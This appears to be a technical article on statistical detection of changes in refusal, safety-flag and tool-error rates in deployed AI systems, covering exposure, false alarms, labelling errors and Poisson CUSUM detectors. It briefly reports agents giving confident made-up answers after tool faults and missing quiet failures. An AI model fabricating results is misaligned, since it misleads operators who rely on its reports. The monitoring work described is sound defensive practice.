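# Monitoring event rates in deployed AI systems: parametric and nonparametric detection

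## Counts, exposure and false alarms

Organisations that run AI systems log what those systems do and count some of the entries, such as outputs that a safety filter flagged, requests that the model refused, and calls to outside tools that returned an error. A rise in one of these counts can be the first visible sign of a bad model update, a broken tool or an attack, but it can also be due to chance. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) traces the statistical problem back to the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart introduced control charts for factories. A control chart plots a number at regular intervals and signals when it leaves its usual range.

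A hypothetical service handles 10,000 requests an hour and normally refuses 1% of them, or 100 an hour. If the log shows 130 refusals in one hour, is something wrong?

### From counts to rates

We can't tell whether the refusal rate has changed from the count of 130 alone, because the count also depends on traffic. An event is a logged occurrence that we count, here a refusal. Exposure is the number of opportunities for an event, here the number of requests, and the event rate is events divided by exposure. If the service handled 13,000 requests in that hour, 130 refusals is a rate of 1% and only the traffic has changed. The opposite mistake, overlooking a real increase in the rate, is easier to miss. In a quiet hour with 7,700 requests, 100 refusals looks normal, but the rate is 1.3%.

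Wheeler, in *What About Charts for Count Data?* (1996), calls exposure the "area of opportunity" and says that a count is not well defined unless its exposure is known. Dividing the count by exposure gives a rate, but rates from hours with fewer requests are noisier. At 3 a.m., when the service receives 1,000 requests, the expected number of refusals is 10, and chance alone will produce 13 or more in about one such hour in five. A rate of 1.3% is therefore weak evidence of a change at 3 a.m., but much stronger evidence at noon, when the service receives many more requests.

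The choice of exposure depends on what the operator wants to measure. If an update doubles the number of tool calls an agent makes per request, and the tools work as well as before, errors per request will double but errors per call will stay flat. An operator checking whether the tools are reliable should therefore divide by calls, while one who cares how often users run into trouble may prefer to divide by requests.

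The baseline is the rate, or pattern of rates, that the operator expects when nothing has gone wrong. For the invented service, it is a constant 1%. Real baselines often differ by hour, customer or model. Heule and Katz report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that the makers of the coding tool Cursor compute baselines separately for each tool and each model.

### False alarms against delay

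Suppose traffic holds at 10,000 requests an hour and each request independently has a 1% chance of refusal. The hourly count of refusals then averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. It reaches 130 or more in roughly one hour in 460, or about once every 19 days, with nothing wrong. Whether a count that high should trigger an alarm depends on how many false alarms, meaning alarms when nothing has changed, the operator will tolerate.

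Two quantities describe the trade-off between false alarms and detection speed. The average run length is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. For a rule that judges each hour by itself, the average run length is 1 divided by the chance of an alarm in an ordinary hour, and the average delay is 1 divided by the chance of an alarm in an hour after the change. The textbook appendix *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (statistical process control, used in manufacturing) sets out both formulas. With normally distributed data and limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, the chance of a false alarm is 0.0027 per point, so the average run length is about 370 points. *Stein EWMA Control Charts for Count Processes* (Weiß, 2024) describes 370 as the textbook target. On hourly data,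 it means a false alarm about every fifteen days.

The invented service has a stricter target of at most one false alarm in 720 hours on average, and it needs to catch a rise in the refusal rate to 1.3%, or 130 refusals an hour. The table gives the results for four thresholds, assuming that requests are independent and the change happens at the start of an hour. The delay includes the hour that sets off the alarm.

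| Alarm when the hourly count reaches | Average run length | Average delay after a rise to 1.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 118 | 24 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 125 | 118 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 132 | about 830 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 140 | about 11,900 hours | 5.0 hours |

The lowest threshold that meets the target is 132, so the 130 refusals in one hour from the opening question do not raise an alarm. If the rate really has gone up, the next hour has a 44% chance of raising one.

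The time to the first false alarm varies widely around its average. The 132 rule has an average run length of 830 hours, but it has about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm within 720 hours.

The table also shows how cheap quiet can be when the change is large. Going from a false alarm every day to one every sixteen months costs less than four hours of extra delay. There is a theorem behind this. Wang and Xie give the classic lower bound: for long average run lengths, no detector can have a worst-case expected delay much below

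log(average run length) / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence each observation carries, on average, for the new distribution over the old. Because of the logarithm, doubling the average run length adds only a fixed amount to the delay. For a rise from 1% to 1.3%, one hour of traffic gives D of about 4.15, and the bound for a 720-hour target comes to 1.6 hours. The bound is exact only in the limit, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that the simple 132 rule, at 2.3 hours, leaves little to gain.

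Small changes take much longer to detect. For a rise from 1% to 1.05%, D falls to about 0.12 and the bound increases to about 53 hours. The 132 rule would need about 169 hours, or a week. Weiß notes that charts which use only the current count can detect sudden, large shifts quickly but are slow to detect small ones. Detectors such as CUSUM add up evidence from hour to hour to detect small shifts sooner.

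### Checking again and again

A significance test at the 5% level, which many operators will try first, suits a single look at one set of data. If the test is repeated every hour on the invented service, each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 71% within a day and 99.98% within a week, and the operator should expect 36 false alarms over 720 hours.

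Re-testing all the data collected so far, instead of only each new hour's, makes errors build up more slowly because successive results overlap, but they still build up. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls the habit of stopping as soon as the result looks significant "peeking at p-values" (a p-value is the chance of data at least this extreme if nothing had changed). Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, report that somebody who peeks without end and stops at the first p-value below the limit will raise a false alarm 100% of the time. At 10,000 samples, a common size for online experiments, peeking can more than double the error rate. They also show a commercial dashboard on which a comparison of two identical versions of a web page crossed the 95% significance line.

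Repeating a standard test even a few times as data accumulate raises the false-alarm rate. In a simulation with fair yes-or-no data, *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) applied a 5% test at five sample sizes between 10 and 200 and got false rejections in 16.5% of 10,000 runs. An anytime-valid method, which is designed for continuous checking, kept the rate to 3.1%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated survey experiments checked after every tenth respondent.

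The closest evidence to AI operations comes from *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), which examined whether a language model that grades another system's answers had itself changed. Li compared the model's grades with fixed human labels, using a 5% test on a rolling window after every new observation. On streams in which nothing changed, the test gave a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on the other. Of the 60 runs on the first dataset in which a change did occur, 16 had their alarm before the change. The test used scores rather than event counts, so the percentages will not carry over to refusals, but repeated testing raises the false alarm rate in the same way.

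Even a good monitor will eventually give a false alarm if its average run length is finite, and this includes the 132 rule. The problem with the hourly 5% test is that 5% is the chance of a false alarm in a single test, while an operator needs to know how often the pager will go off. For a rule that judges each hour separately, this can be fixed by choosing the threshold to give the desired average run length. Detectors that accumulate evidence need more complex methods.

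### Spikes, shifts and drifts

So far we have assumed that the rate changes abruptly and stays at its new level. Rates can also jump for an hour and fall back, or rise slowly over weeks, and a rule that detects one of these patterns well may detect another poorly.

If refusals on the invented service rise to 1.3% for a single hour, the 132 rule has a 44% chance of catching the spike, and no later hour offers another chance. If the rise lasts, the rule has about a 95% chance of raising an alarm within five hours. Waiting for confirmation therefore does little harm when a shift lasts, but it misses a one-hour spike entirely. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* makes a similar distinction, using three-standard-deviation limits for moderate to large changes that may be brief, and rules based on runs of points on one side of the centre line for smaller changes that persist.

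Whether a spike or a lasting change matters more depends on the cause. One user's script can produce a spike. For deployed language models, Xie (2026) emphasizes lasting changes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, because a new model version, retrieval source or refusal policy moves the whole system into a different regime, and treating the results as isolated errors would miss that.

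Slow drift is hard to detect because the baseline can drift with it. If the refusal rate climbs by 0.01 percentage points a day, after thirty days it reaches 1.3%, the change the operator wanted to catch. But an operator who compares each hour with the average of the previous seven days will see an excess of only about 3.5 refusals an hour throughout, which is well within the noise. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises operators of AI agents not to rely only on static thresholds, because gradual drift may never cross one and still add up to a significant change. A fixed baseline lets the drift accumulate against it, but harmless changes in the user population accumulate too.

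### What parametric and nonparametric detectors assume

The threshold of 132 came from an assumption about how refusals behave, and detectors differ in how much they assume.

Some of the argument over this confuses single requests with hourly totals. Any yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a request ends in a refusal, follows a Bernoulli distribution, which is fully described by the chance of a yes. The dispute is about the total for the hour. For that total to follow the binomial distribution, Wheeler requires, among other things, that the chance be the same for every item and that one item's outcome not affect the next. If both hold, the total is binomial, and for rare events it is very nearly Poisson, with a variance equal to its mean. If either fails, the total can behave quite differently, even though each outcome is still Bernoulli.

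Suppose client software resends each refused request four times and is refused each time. Refusals can still average 100 an hour, but they now arrive in about 20 bursts of five. The standard deviation rises from 10 to about 22, an example of overdispersion, and the 132 rule gives a false alarm about every 13 hours instead of every 830.

A parametric detector assumes a count distribution known up to a few parameters. Once the operator assumes a Poisson distribution, the baseline rate determines everything else, including how often a count of 132 will occur by chance. This leaves little to estimate, but the bursts show the risk that the assumed distribution is wrong. *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) states the general problem that when the distributional assumption fails, the chart's nominal average run length is no longer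 reliable.

A nonparametric detector does not assume a particular distribution for the counts. One simple version ranks the current hour's rate among past hours, and it handles the bursts because the past hours also contain bursts. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (2017) describes such charts as valid "regardless of the true underlying distribution". That is fair for the shape of the distribution, but ranking still relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the observations would not change their joint distribution. This assumption fails for a service that behaves differently at night than during the day. Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models, since users adapt to earlier answers, retrieval sources change and tools create feedback loops. Other nonparametric detectors instead make the weaker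 assumption that the conditional mean, the average expected given everything seen so far, stays below a stated bound. A busy Monday can still violate this assumption.

Wang and Xie argue that nonparametric methods are unnecessary, and may perform worse, when an operator can specify the distribution reasonably well. The choice of method for a given stream of refusals should therefore depend on which assumption its history supports.

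There is little official guidance on that question. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a survey of the field by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with more than 250 participants, and it lists a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools as a gap affecting every kind of monitoring. Participants wanted baselines, and then "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. How often to check was an open question, and one participant asked how the statistics should change between development and production. The report records what practitioners said and does not test or recommend any method. It also raises the possibility that useful monitoring research from outside AI is being overlooked.

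## How flags, refusals and tool errors are recorded

The calculations so far took the hourly count of refusals as given. In a real service, an error code, a list of phrases, a second model or a person has to label each output or tool call before it can be counted, and some of the labels are wrong. If labelling mistakes become more or less common, the count changes even when the AI system behaves as before.

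### Refusals

Refusals that arrive with a code are the easiest to count. *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes one such code. When a safety classifier stops a response, the API (the interface through which an operator's software calls the model) returns the stop reason "refusal" with a category. The code covers only these interventions, so the operator needs another way to label refusals that the model writes in ordinary prose. The page also describes retrying a refused request on a fallback model. If the fallback answers, the log contains two model calls and one refusal, but the user never saw a refusal.

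Providers signal refusals in different ways. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked OpenAI and DeepSeek models to reproduce the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4.1 refused only in prose. GPT-5 refused sometimes in prose and sometimes with error code 400, which normally means that the caller sent a malformed request. OpenAI's documentation did not mention this use of the code. DeepSeek often returned the same code and called the request invalid, although its format was correct. An operator who sorts errors by code alone will therefore record refusals returned as error 400 as bugs in their own software.

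To detect refusals in prose, Dai and colleagues read each model's first batch of responses and listed telltale phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but" for GPT-4.1. They needed an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. An operator who kept the old list after that upgrade could have recorded a drop in refusals when only the wording had changed.

Phrase lists also miss responses that evade a request without declining it, for example by summarising the text or cutting parts of it. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the page on abortion another 100 times, it refused explicitly 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. Their published refusal rates, 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5, exclude evasions, so some of the difference may come from GPT-5 evading more often.

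Phrase matching has been more accurate in some tests than in others. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, and its overall accuracy was 77.5%. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals. That test used only responses on which the human annotators agreed, which probably made it easier.

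A model judge, a language model instructed to classify responses, can recognise refusals that use none of the usual phrases, but judges sometimes disagree. In *RAW*, a study of how users react to refusals, Kireyev (2026) labelled conversations from 15 deployed models with GPT-5.4-mini, and used WildGuard where a content filter rejected the call to GPT-5.4-mini. The two judges agreed on 89% of the first responses that both labelled. On one set of GPT-4o-mini conversations, however, WildGuard classed 82% of the original refusals as compliance. Using WildGuard alone cut the number of refusals in that set from 978 to 339, so an operator who switched judges would have seen refusals fall by about two-thirds with no change in the model. Kireyev suspects the reason is that GPT-4o-mini often gives soft refusals, which decline a request but offer something else.

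People have trouble with these cases too. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. The operator has to define a refusal before measuring anyone's accuracy. Under the written rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a deflection with no substance counts as a refusal, and so does an answer to a harmful request that leaves out the actionable details. A request for clarification counts as ambiguous. Another operator could reasonably choose different rules, but for an alarm, keeping the rules the same matters more than which ones the operator chooses.

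Kireyev paid about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations for a judge's labels and waited between 2 and 24 hours for each batch. At that price, labelling every request on the invented service would cost about $3 an hour, which many operators could afford. The wait is a bigger problem, because the 132 rule already takes 2.3 hours on average to detect a rise to 1.3%, and waiting for labels would add to that.

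### Flagged outputs

Safety filters and quality judges flag outputs, but a flag can fail to reach the log. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used generated test conversations to study a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. Its scoring form had no category for either, so 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". The scores had no effect on the gate, because its developers had connected it only to crashes, missing responses and a few hard-coded checks. A chart of gate failures would have stayed at zero throughout. Operators can test for such gaps by feeding known defects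 into the system and checking that they reach the log.

The choice of exposure can also reverse a comparison. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five coding models invent names of software packages. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned, at 5.02%, and the lowest rate per response, at 2.15%, because it refused 31.5% of the prompts and refusals contain no package names. Similarly, if refusals rise over time on a single service, flags per request will tend to fall, even if the answers users get are as bad as before. Counting flags per answered request would avoid this.

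### Tool errors

Tool errors look simpler, because software usually raises them with a code attached, but many of them are harmless. Heule and Katz describe how Cursor separates the harmless ones from the rest. Its harness, the code that runs the model's tool calls, sorts expected errors by cause:

- InvalidArguments and UnexpectedEnvironment cover mistakes by the model and contradictions in the material it is working from.
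- ProviderError covers outages at outside vendors, such as a web search service.
- Timeout and UserAborted cover most of the rest.

Cursor labels any error that fits no class as unknown and treats it as a bug in the harness. An alert fires whenever any tool's unknown error rate exceeds a fixed threshold. This rule doesn't require historical data because there should be no unknown errors.

Expected errors have no such natural limit. A file search may time out because the tool has become slow, or because the codebase is huge and the model wrote an inefficient query. Cursor alerts when the rate of these errors is significantly above the baseline for that tool and model, since models make mistakes with tools at different rates. Heule and Katz don't give the fixed threshold or the test they use for "significantly", so their account is better evidence for separating expected errors from others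 than for any particular detector.

The sorting needs upkeep because a vendor may reword an error message. Outages that used to count as ProviderError may then be counted as unknown errors and set off the fixed threshold. The error count also depends on how retries are logged. A harness that logs only the final attempt omits errors that a retry fixed, while one that logs every attempt can record a single outage as a burst of errors.

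### Silent tool failures

Some tool failures never produce an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent API failure as a well-formed response that has the success code 200 but does not answer the request.

*SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) gives an example from a search API with filters for job seniority and company size. A search for "vp" with the size range "51,200" found 28,417 records. The search found none when "vp" was replaced with "vice_president", a term the vendor does not use. It found 160,884 when the range was written as "51-200", exactly as many as with no size filter, so the API had evidently ignored the filter. The API reported success for every call, so a count of tool errors would have been zero.

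Agents can report tool errors themselves, but they do so less reliably when the error is not explicit. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into tool calls by six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, although some of those trials contained genuine errors from the test environment. Instructing the agents to check each result did not improve detection. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident, made-up answer, which can easily look like a success in the log.

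*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed a personal-assistant agent in production that had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. The tests and checks kept passing through most of the agent's silent failures, which lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. About 70% of these failures were found when a person noticed something wrong in the output, though this percentage may not generalise because it comes from one system.

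To monitor silent failures, an operator has to turn them into countable events. SilentGuard, the system proposed in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, checks every tool result and re-checks once if a result fails. For the search API above, a filter that leaves the number of results unchanged would be suspicious. The operator can then chart failed checks and empty results like any other event, though the chart will only cover faults that somebody thought to check for.

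### How labelling errors distort the rate

Two numbers summarise a labeller's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real events that it labels as events, and the false positive rate is the share of non-events that it wrongly labels as events. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest runs daily to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. If the labeller's error rates are about the same for all items, then

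observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a safety filter with 90% sensitivity checks 10,000 outputs an hour on the invented service, and 0.1% of those outputs actually break the rules.

| Case | True rate | False positive rate | Observed rate | Flags per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1% | 1% | 1.09% | 109 |
| Violations triple | 0.3% | 1% | 1.27% | 127 |
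| Only the filter gets worse | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.29% | 129 |

In a normal hour, only 9 of the 109 flags are real violations. Tripling the number of violations raises the flag count by 16%, and a small rise in the filter's false positive rate raises it slightly more. No detector, parametric or nonparametric, can distinguish these two cases from the counts alone.

For rare events, as Dobi and colleagues point out, false positives matter much more than missed events. A labeller with 90% sensitivity misses a tenth of the few real events, while its false positives come from the 99.9% of outputs with nothing wrong. A more accurate labeller can therefore give a worse estimate of the event rate. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the model judge had an accuracy of 90%, compared with 77.5% for the phrase list, but it labelled 12.3% of compliant answers as refusals, compared with 3.8% for the list. If those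 error rates held on a service where 1% of responses are real refusals, the judge would label 13.1% of responses as refusals and the list 4.3%. Everyday traffic probably has fewer borderline answers than that test, so both should do better there, but an operator would have to measure the error rates on their own traffic.

### Correcting for labelling errors

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

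true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

For the normal hour in the table, this gives (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is the correct rate. The correction works only if the error rates are right. If the false positive rate has risen to 1.2% and the operator still uses 1%, the corrected rate is 0.32%, and violations appear to have tripled.

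The filter's error rates are estimated from a limited number of human checks. If people check 1,000 harmless outputs and find that the filter flagged 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With an observed rate of 1.09%, the true rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses error rates estimated from human labels in the correction and gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. Hourly counts also vary by chance. In about 18% of normal hours, the filter will flag fewer than 100 outputs, which makes the corrected rate negative.

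*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity is not far above the false positive rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. For the agents in Kraishan's experiment, that difference is 32 percentage points for silent faults, so the correction roughly triples any error in the observed rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the correction cannot recover the true rate when the observed rate is zero, as it is for the ordering agent's gate.

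Reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge's errors are equally common on all of them. The *RAW* results cast doubt on this, because WildGuard classed between 4% and 82% of refusals as compliance, depending on the model and traffic.

Even when the correction works, it rarely improves an alarm, because with fixed error rates it only shifts and stretches the series. A detector whose threshold is adjusted to match will fire at the same moments as before. Trusting an alarm requires evidence that the labeller has not changed. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues report the uncorrected rate and track both error rates on human-checked samples. Their conditions for applying the correction include a false positive rate above about a tenth of the measured rate; in the example above, it is more than nine-tenths. When an alert fires, they relabel the same items and send the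 most influential positives to experts before accepting that the change is real.

### A minimum log record

To investigate an alarm, an operator needs one record for every request or tool call, including those where nothing went wrong.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Time | When the request or call happened, and when the label arrived if that was later |
| Exposure | What the record counts as: a request, an answered request or a tool call |
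| User or session | A pseudonymous identifier, so that repeated events from one source stand out |
| Model version | The exact version, since a provider can change the model behind a general name |
| Labeller version | The judge model and its prompt, or the phrase list, with any threshold |
| Tool | The tool's name and version, and the error class if the call failed |

One of Kireyev's two data sources lacked two of these fields, times and user identifiers, so the analysis could not adjust for time or user. The other source had both, and they showed that refusal rates drifted and that many conversations came from the same users.

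The label should have a third value for items that the labeller failed to process. In Kireyev's data, about 1% of conversations had no label even with a second judge. On the invented service that would be 100 requests an hour, as many as the refusals, and recording them as "no refusal" could hide a real rise in refusals. Operators should also keep the outputs where privacy rules allow, so that they can run a new labeller on old traffic before it replaces the current one. Dobi and colleagues periodically relabel past samples to keep old and new rates comparable.

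## Detectors built on Poisson and binomial counts

Parametric detectors for hourly counts usually assume a binomial or a Poisson distribution, and both follow from assumptions about single requests.

### From single requests to hourly counts

Suppose the service receives n requests in an hour, each has the same probability p of ending in a refusal, and no outcome affects another. Independence lets us multiply probabilities, so any particular sequence of outcomes with k refusals has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Because p is the same for every request, it doesn't matter where in the sequence the refusals fall. We only need to count the sequences with k refusals, and there are n! / (k! (n − k)!) of them. Multiplying the two gives the binomial distribution:

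P(k refusals) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

Its mean is np and its variance is np(1 − p), which for the invented service are 100 and 99.

The Poisson distribution is the limit for rare events. Write λ for the mean np and rearrange the binomial formula as

(λ^k / k!) × [n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) / n^k] × (1 − λ/n)^n × (1 − λ/n)^(−k).

Now let n grow while λ stays fixed, so that each request becomes less and less likely to end in a refusal. The square bracket and the last factor both approach 1, and (1 − λ/n)^n approaches e^(−λ). What remains is

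P(k refusals) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!,

which is the Poisson distribution.

The binomial and Poisson distributions nearly agree at a refusal rate of 1%. The rule that raises an alarm at 132 refusals has an average run length of about 830 hours under the binomial and about 790 under the Poisson. The choice matters more for common events. If 30% of requests led to an event, the binomial variance would be only 70% of the Poisson variance, so Poisson limits would be too wide. Weiß treats the binomial as the default for counts with a fixed maximum and the Poisson as a common choice for counts without one. The number of requests is a maximum for refusals, but not for tool errors if an agent calls several tools per request.

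Independence is the assumption in the derivation that matters most for an alarm. Wheeler's condition that every item have the same chance is stricter than an operator needs. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 requests have a 0.5% chance of refusal and the other 1,000 have a 5.5% chance. The mean is still 100, and the variance is about 97, slightly less than before. Counts become overdispersed when the mix changes from hour to hour, or when something raises the chance of refusal for many requests at once. The negative binomial distribution is then a common replacement for the Poisson.

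### Limits on a single window

The simplest detector compares each hour's count with a fixed limit, traditionally three standard deviations above the mean. A Poisson count with a mean of 100 has a standard deviation of 10, so the limit is 130 and the alarm goes off at 131.

If the counts were normally distributed, the chance of exceeding this limit would be 0.00135 an hour and the average run length 741 hours, just meeting the target of one false alarm in 720. According to course notes from Auburn University, the usual three-sigma error rates hold only for normally distributed data, and Poisson counts have a longer upper tail. The exact Poisson chance of more than 130 refusals is about 0.0017, or one false alarm every 586 hours. This narrowly misses the target, so the operator has to go up to 132.

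When traffic varies, the limit has to vary too. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives the formula for a u chart, which plots events per unit of exposure. If the baseline is λ events per unit and the hour contains k units, the limits are

λ ± 3 × √(λ / k).

With 1,000 requests as the unit, the service has λ = 10 events per unit. A normal hour has 10,000 requests (k = 10), which gives an upper limit of 13 events per thousand requests, or 1.3%. At 3 a.m., when there are only 1,000 requests (k = 1), the limit rises to 19.5 per thousand, or 1.95%.

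The normal approximation gets worse as counts get smaller. At 3 a.m. the three-sigma rule fires at 20 refusals, and chance alone produces that many in about one such hour in 290. An operator can avoid this by taking each hour's limit directly from the Poisson distribution. To keep the false alarm chance below 1 in 720, the limit at 3 a.m. has to be 22 refusals, a rate of 2.2%. If the true rate rises to 1.3%, a 3 a.m. hour has only about a 1.4% chance of raising an alarm.

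The formula also gives a lower limit, which is useful because a fall in refusals can mean that a safety filter has stopped working. The lower limit is 70 refusals in a normal hour and 0.5 at 3 a.m., so at 3 a.m. only an hour with no refusals would trigger an alert.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), cites a proof that single-window charts maximise the chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens, for a given false alarm rate. But these charts ignore counts from earlier windows. Two hours in a row with 128 refusals are much stronger evidence of a change than one, yet the 132 rule raises no alarm in either case.

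### The Poisson CUSUM

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence. To build one for the invented service, we compare two explanations of an hour with x refusals: a Poisson count with mean 100 and a Poisson count with mean 130. The log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of the second probability divided by the first. The factorials cancel, which leaves

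x × log(130/100) − (130 − 100) = 0.262x − 30.

This is positive when x is above the reference value of 30 / 0.262, or 114.3, and negative when x is below it. An hour with more refusals than that is evidence that the rate has risen, even though 115 refusals would be unremarkable on their own.

The operator doesn't know when the change began, if it did. So for every possible starting hour we add up the log-likelihood ratios from that hour to the present, and take the largest sum. Wang and Xie show why this takes almost no work. When a new hour arrives, every sum changes by the same amount, so the largest one stays the largest. The only other option is that no change has happened yet, which has a sum of zero. This gives the recursion

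new total = max(0, old total + 0.262x − 30).

The operator has to store only one number, the running total. Dividing everything by 0.262 expresses that total in refusals, which are easier to read. Each hour, the operator adds the new count, subtracts 114.3, and resets the total to zero if it is negative.

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold b. Wang and Xie prove that the average run length is at least e^b. When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio, which is e raised to the sum, stays at 1 on average, so a run of evidence that starts from zero has at most a 1 in e^b chance of reaching b before it falls back. A false alarm therefore takes at least e^b such runs on average, and each run lasts at least an hour. For a target of 720 hours, b = log(720) = 6.58 is enough, or 25.1 when measured in refusals.

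Here are six invented hours, with a change at the start of hour 4:

| Hour | Refusals | Refusals minus 114.3 | CUSUM total, in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | −17.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 118 | +3.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 96 | −18.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 127 | +12.7 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 121 | +6.7 | 19.4 |
| 6 | 129 | +14.7 | 34.1 |

The total passes 25.1 in hour 6 and triggers the alarm. No single hour reached 132, so the single-window rule would not have raised one. The total was last at zero at the end of hour 3, which suggests that the change began in hour 4. Figueroa-López and Ólafsson (2016) point out in *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* that this is the maximum likelihood estimate of when the change happened. An operator can read it from the total without further calculation and knows which deployments to look at first.

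Varying exposure is easy to include. For an hour with N requests, the log-likelihood ratio is 0.262x − 0.003N, so at 3 a.m. the reference value falls to 11.4. A quiet hour adds about a tenth as much evidence as a normal one, but that evidence stays in the running total. To catch a fall in refusals, the operator can run a second CUSUM alongside the first, though each extra detector adds false alarms. A CUSUM designed for a drop to 70 has a reference value of 84.1 and adds up the shortfalls below it.

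### How long CUSUM takes

After the refusal rate rises to 1.3%, the total climbs by an average of 4.11 an hour in the original units. This average is the divergence D from the earlier lower bound on delay, calculated for Poisson counts. CUSUM's approximate delay is the threshold, log(average run length), divided by D, which is the same formula as the bound. The approximate delays are therefore again 1.6 hours for a rise to 130 refusals an hour and 53 hours for a rise to 105.

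These figures are approximate. Under the Poisson model, the table's CUSUM, with a threshold of 25.1 refusals, takes about 2.3 hours on average to detect the rise to 130. It can only raise an alarm at the end of an hour, and by then the total is usually well past the threshold. Its average run length before a false alarm is about 4,300 hours, six times what the operator asked for, because e^b is only a lower limit. This CUSUM is as fast as the 132 rule and gives less than a fifth as many false alarms.

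An operator who wants faster detection can lower the threshold until the average run length is close to 720 hours. For a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 130, that threshold is about 18.5 refusals, and the alarm in the example would have come in hour 5. The next table compares this CUSUM with the 132 rule and with a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 105, which has a reference value of 102.5. All figures are approximate and assume Poisson counts.

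| Detector | Average run length | Delay, rise to 130 | Delay, rise to 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 132 | 790 hours | 2.3 hours | 162 hours |
| CUSUM designed for 130 | 730 hours | 1.9 hours | 105 hours |
| CUSUM designed for 105 | 720 hours | 3.5 hours | 29 hours |

For the large rise, CUSUM saves less than half an hour, and I doubt many operators would notice.

For the small rise, the right CUSUM cuts the delay from about a week to little more than a day. The formula overestimates this delay at 53 hours because it is reliable only for long average run lengths, and an average run length of 720 hours is short when each hour provides so little evidence.

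The table also shows that a CUSUM designed for the wrong size of change takes longer to detect the actual one. The CUSUM for 130 takes more than three times as long as the CUSUM for 105 to detect the small rise, and the CUSUM for 105 takes nearly twice as long as the CUSUM for 130 to detect the large one.

An operator can also choose where the total starts. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) describes a version in which the total starts partway to the threshold instead of at zero. This makes sense just after a new model goes live, when a problem may already be present, but it also makes the first false alarm come sooner.

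### When CUSUM is optimal

CUSUM began as a heuristic, and the proof that other detectors can't do much better came later. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed comparing only detectors whose average run length is at least some chosen value. The best of these is the one with the smallest worst-case average detection delay, where the worst case is taken over every possible time of the change and every possible history before it.

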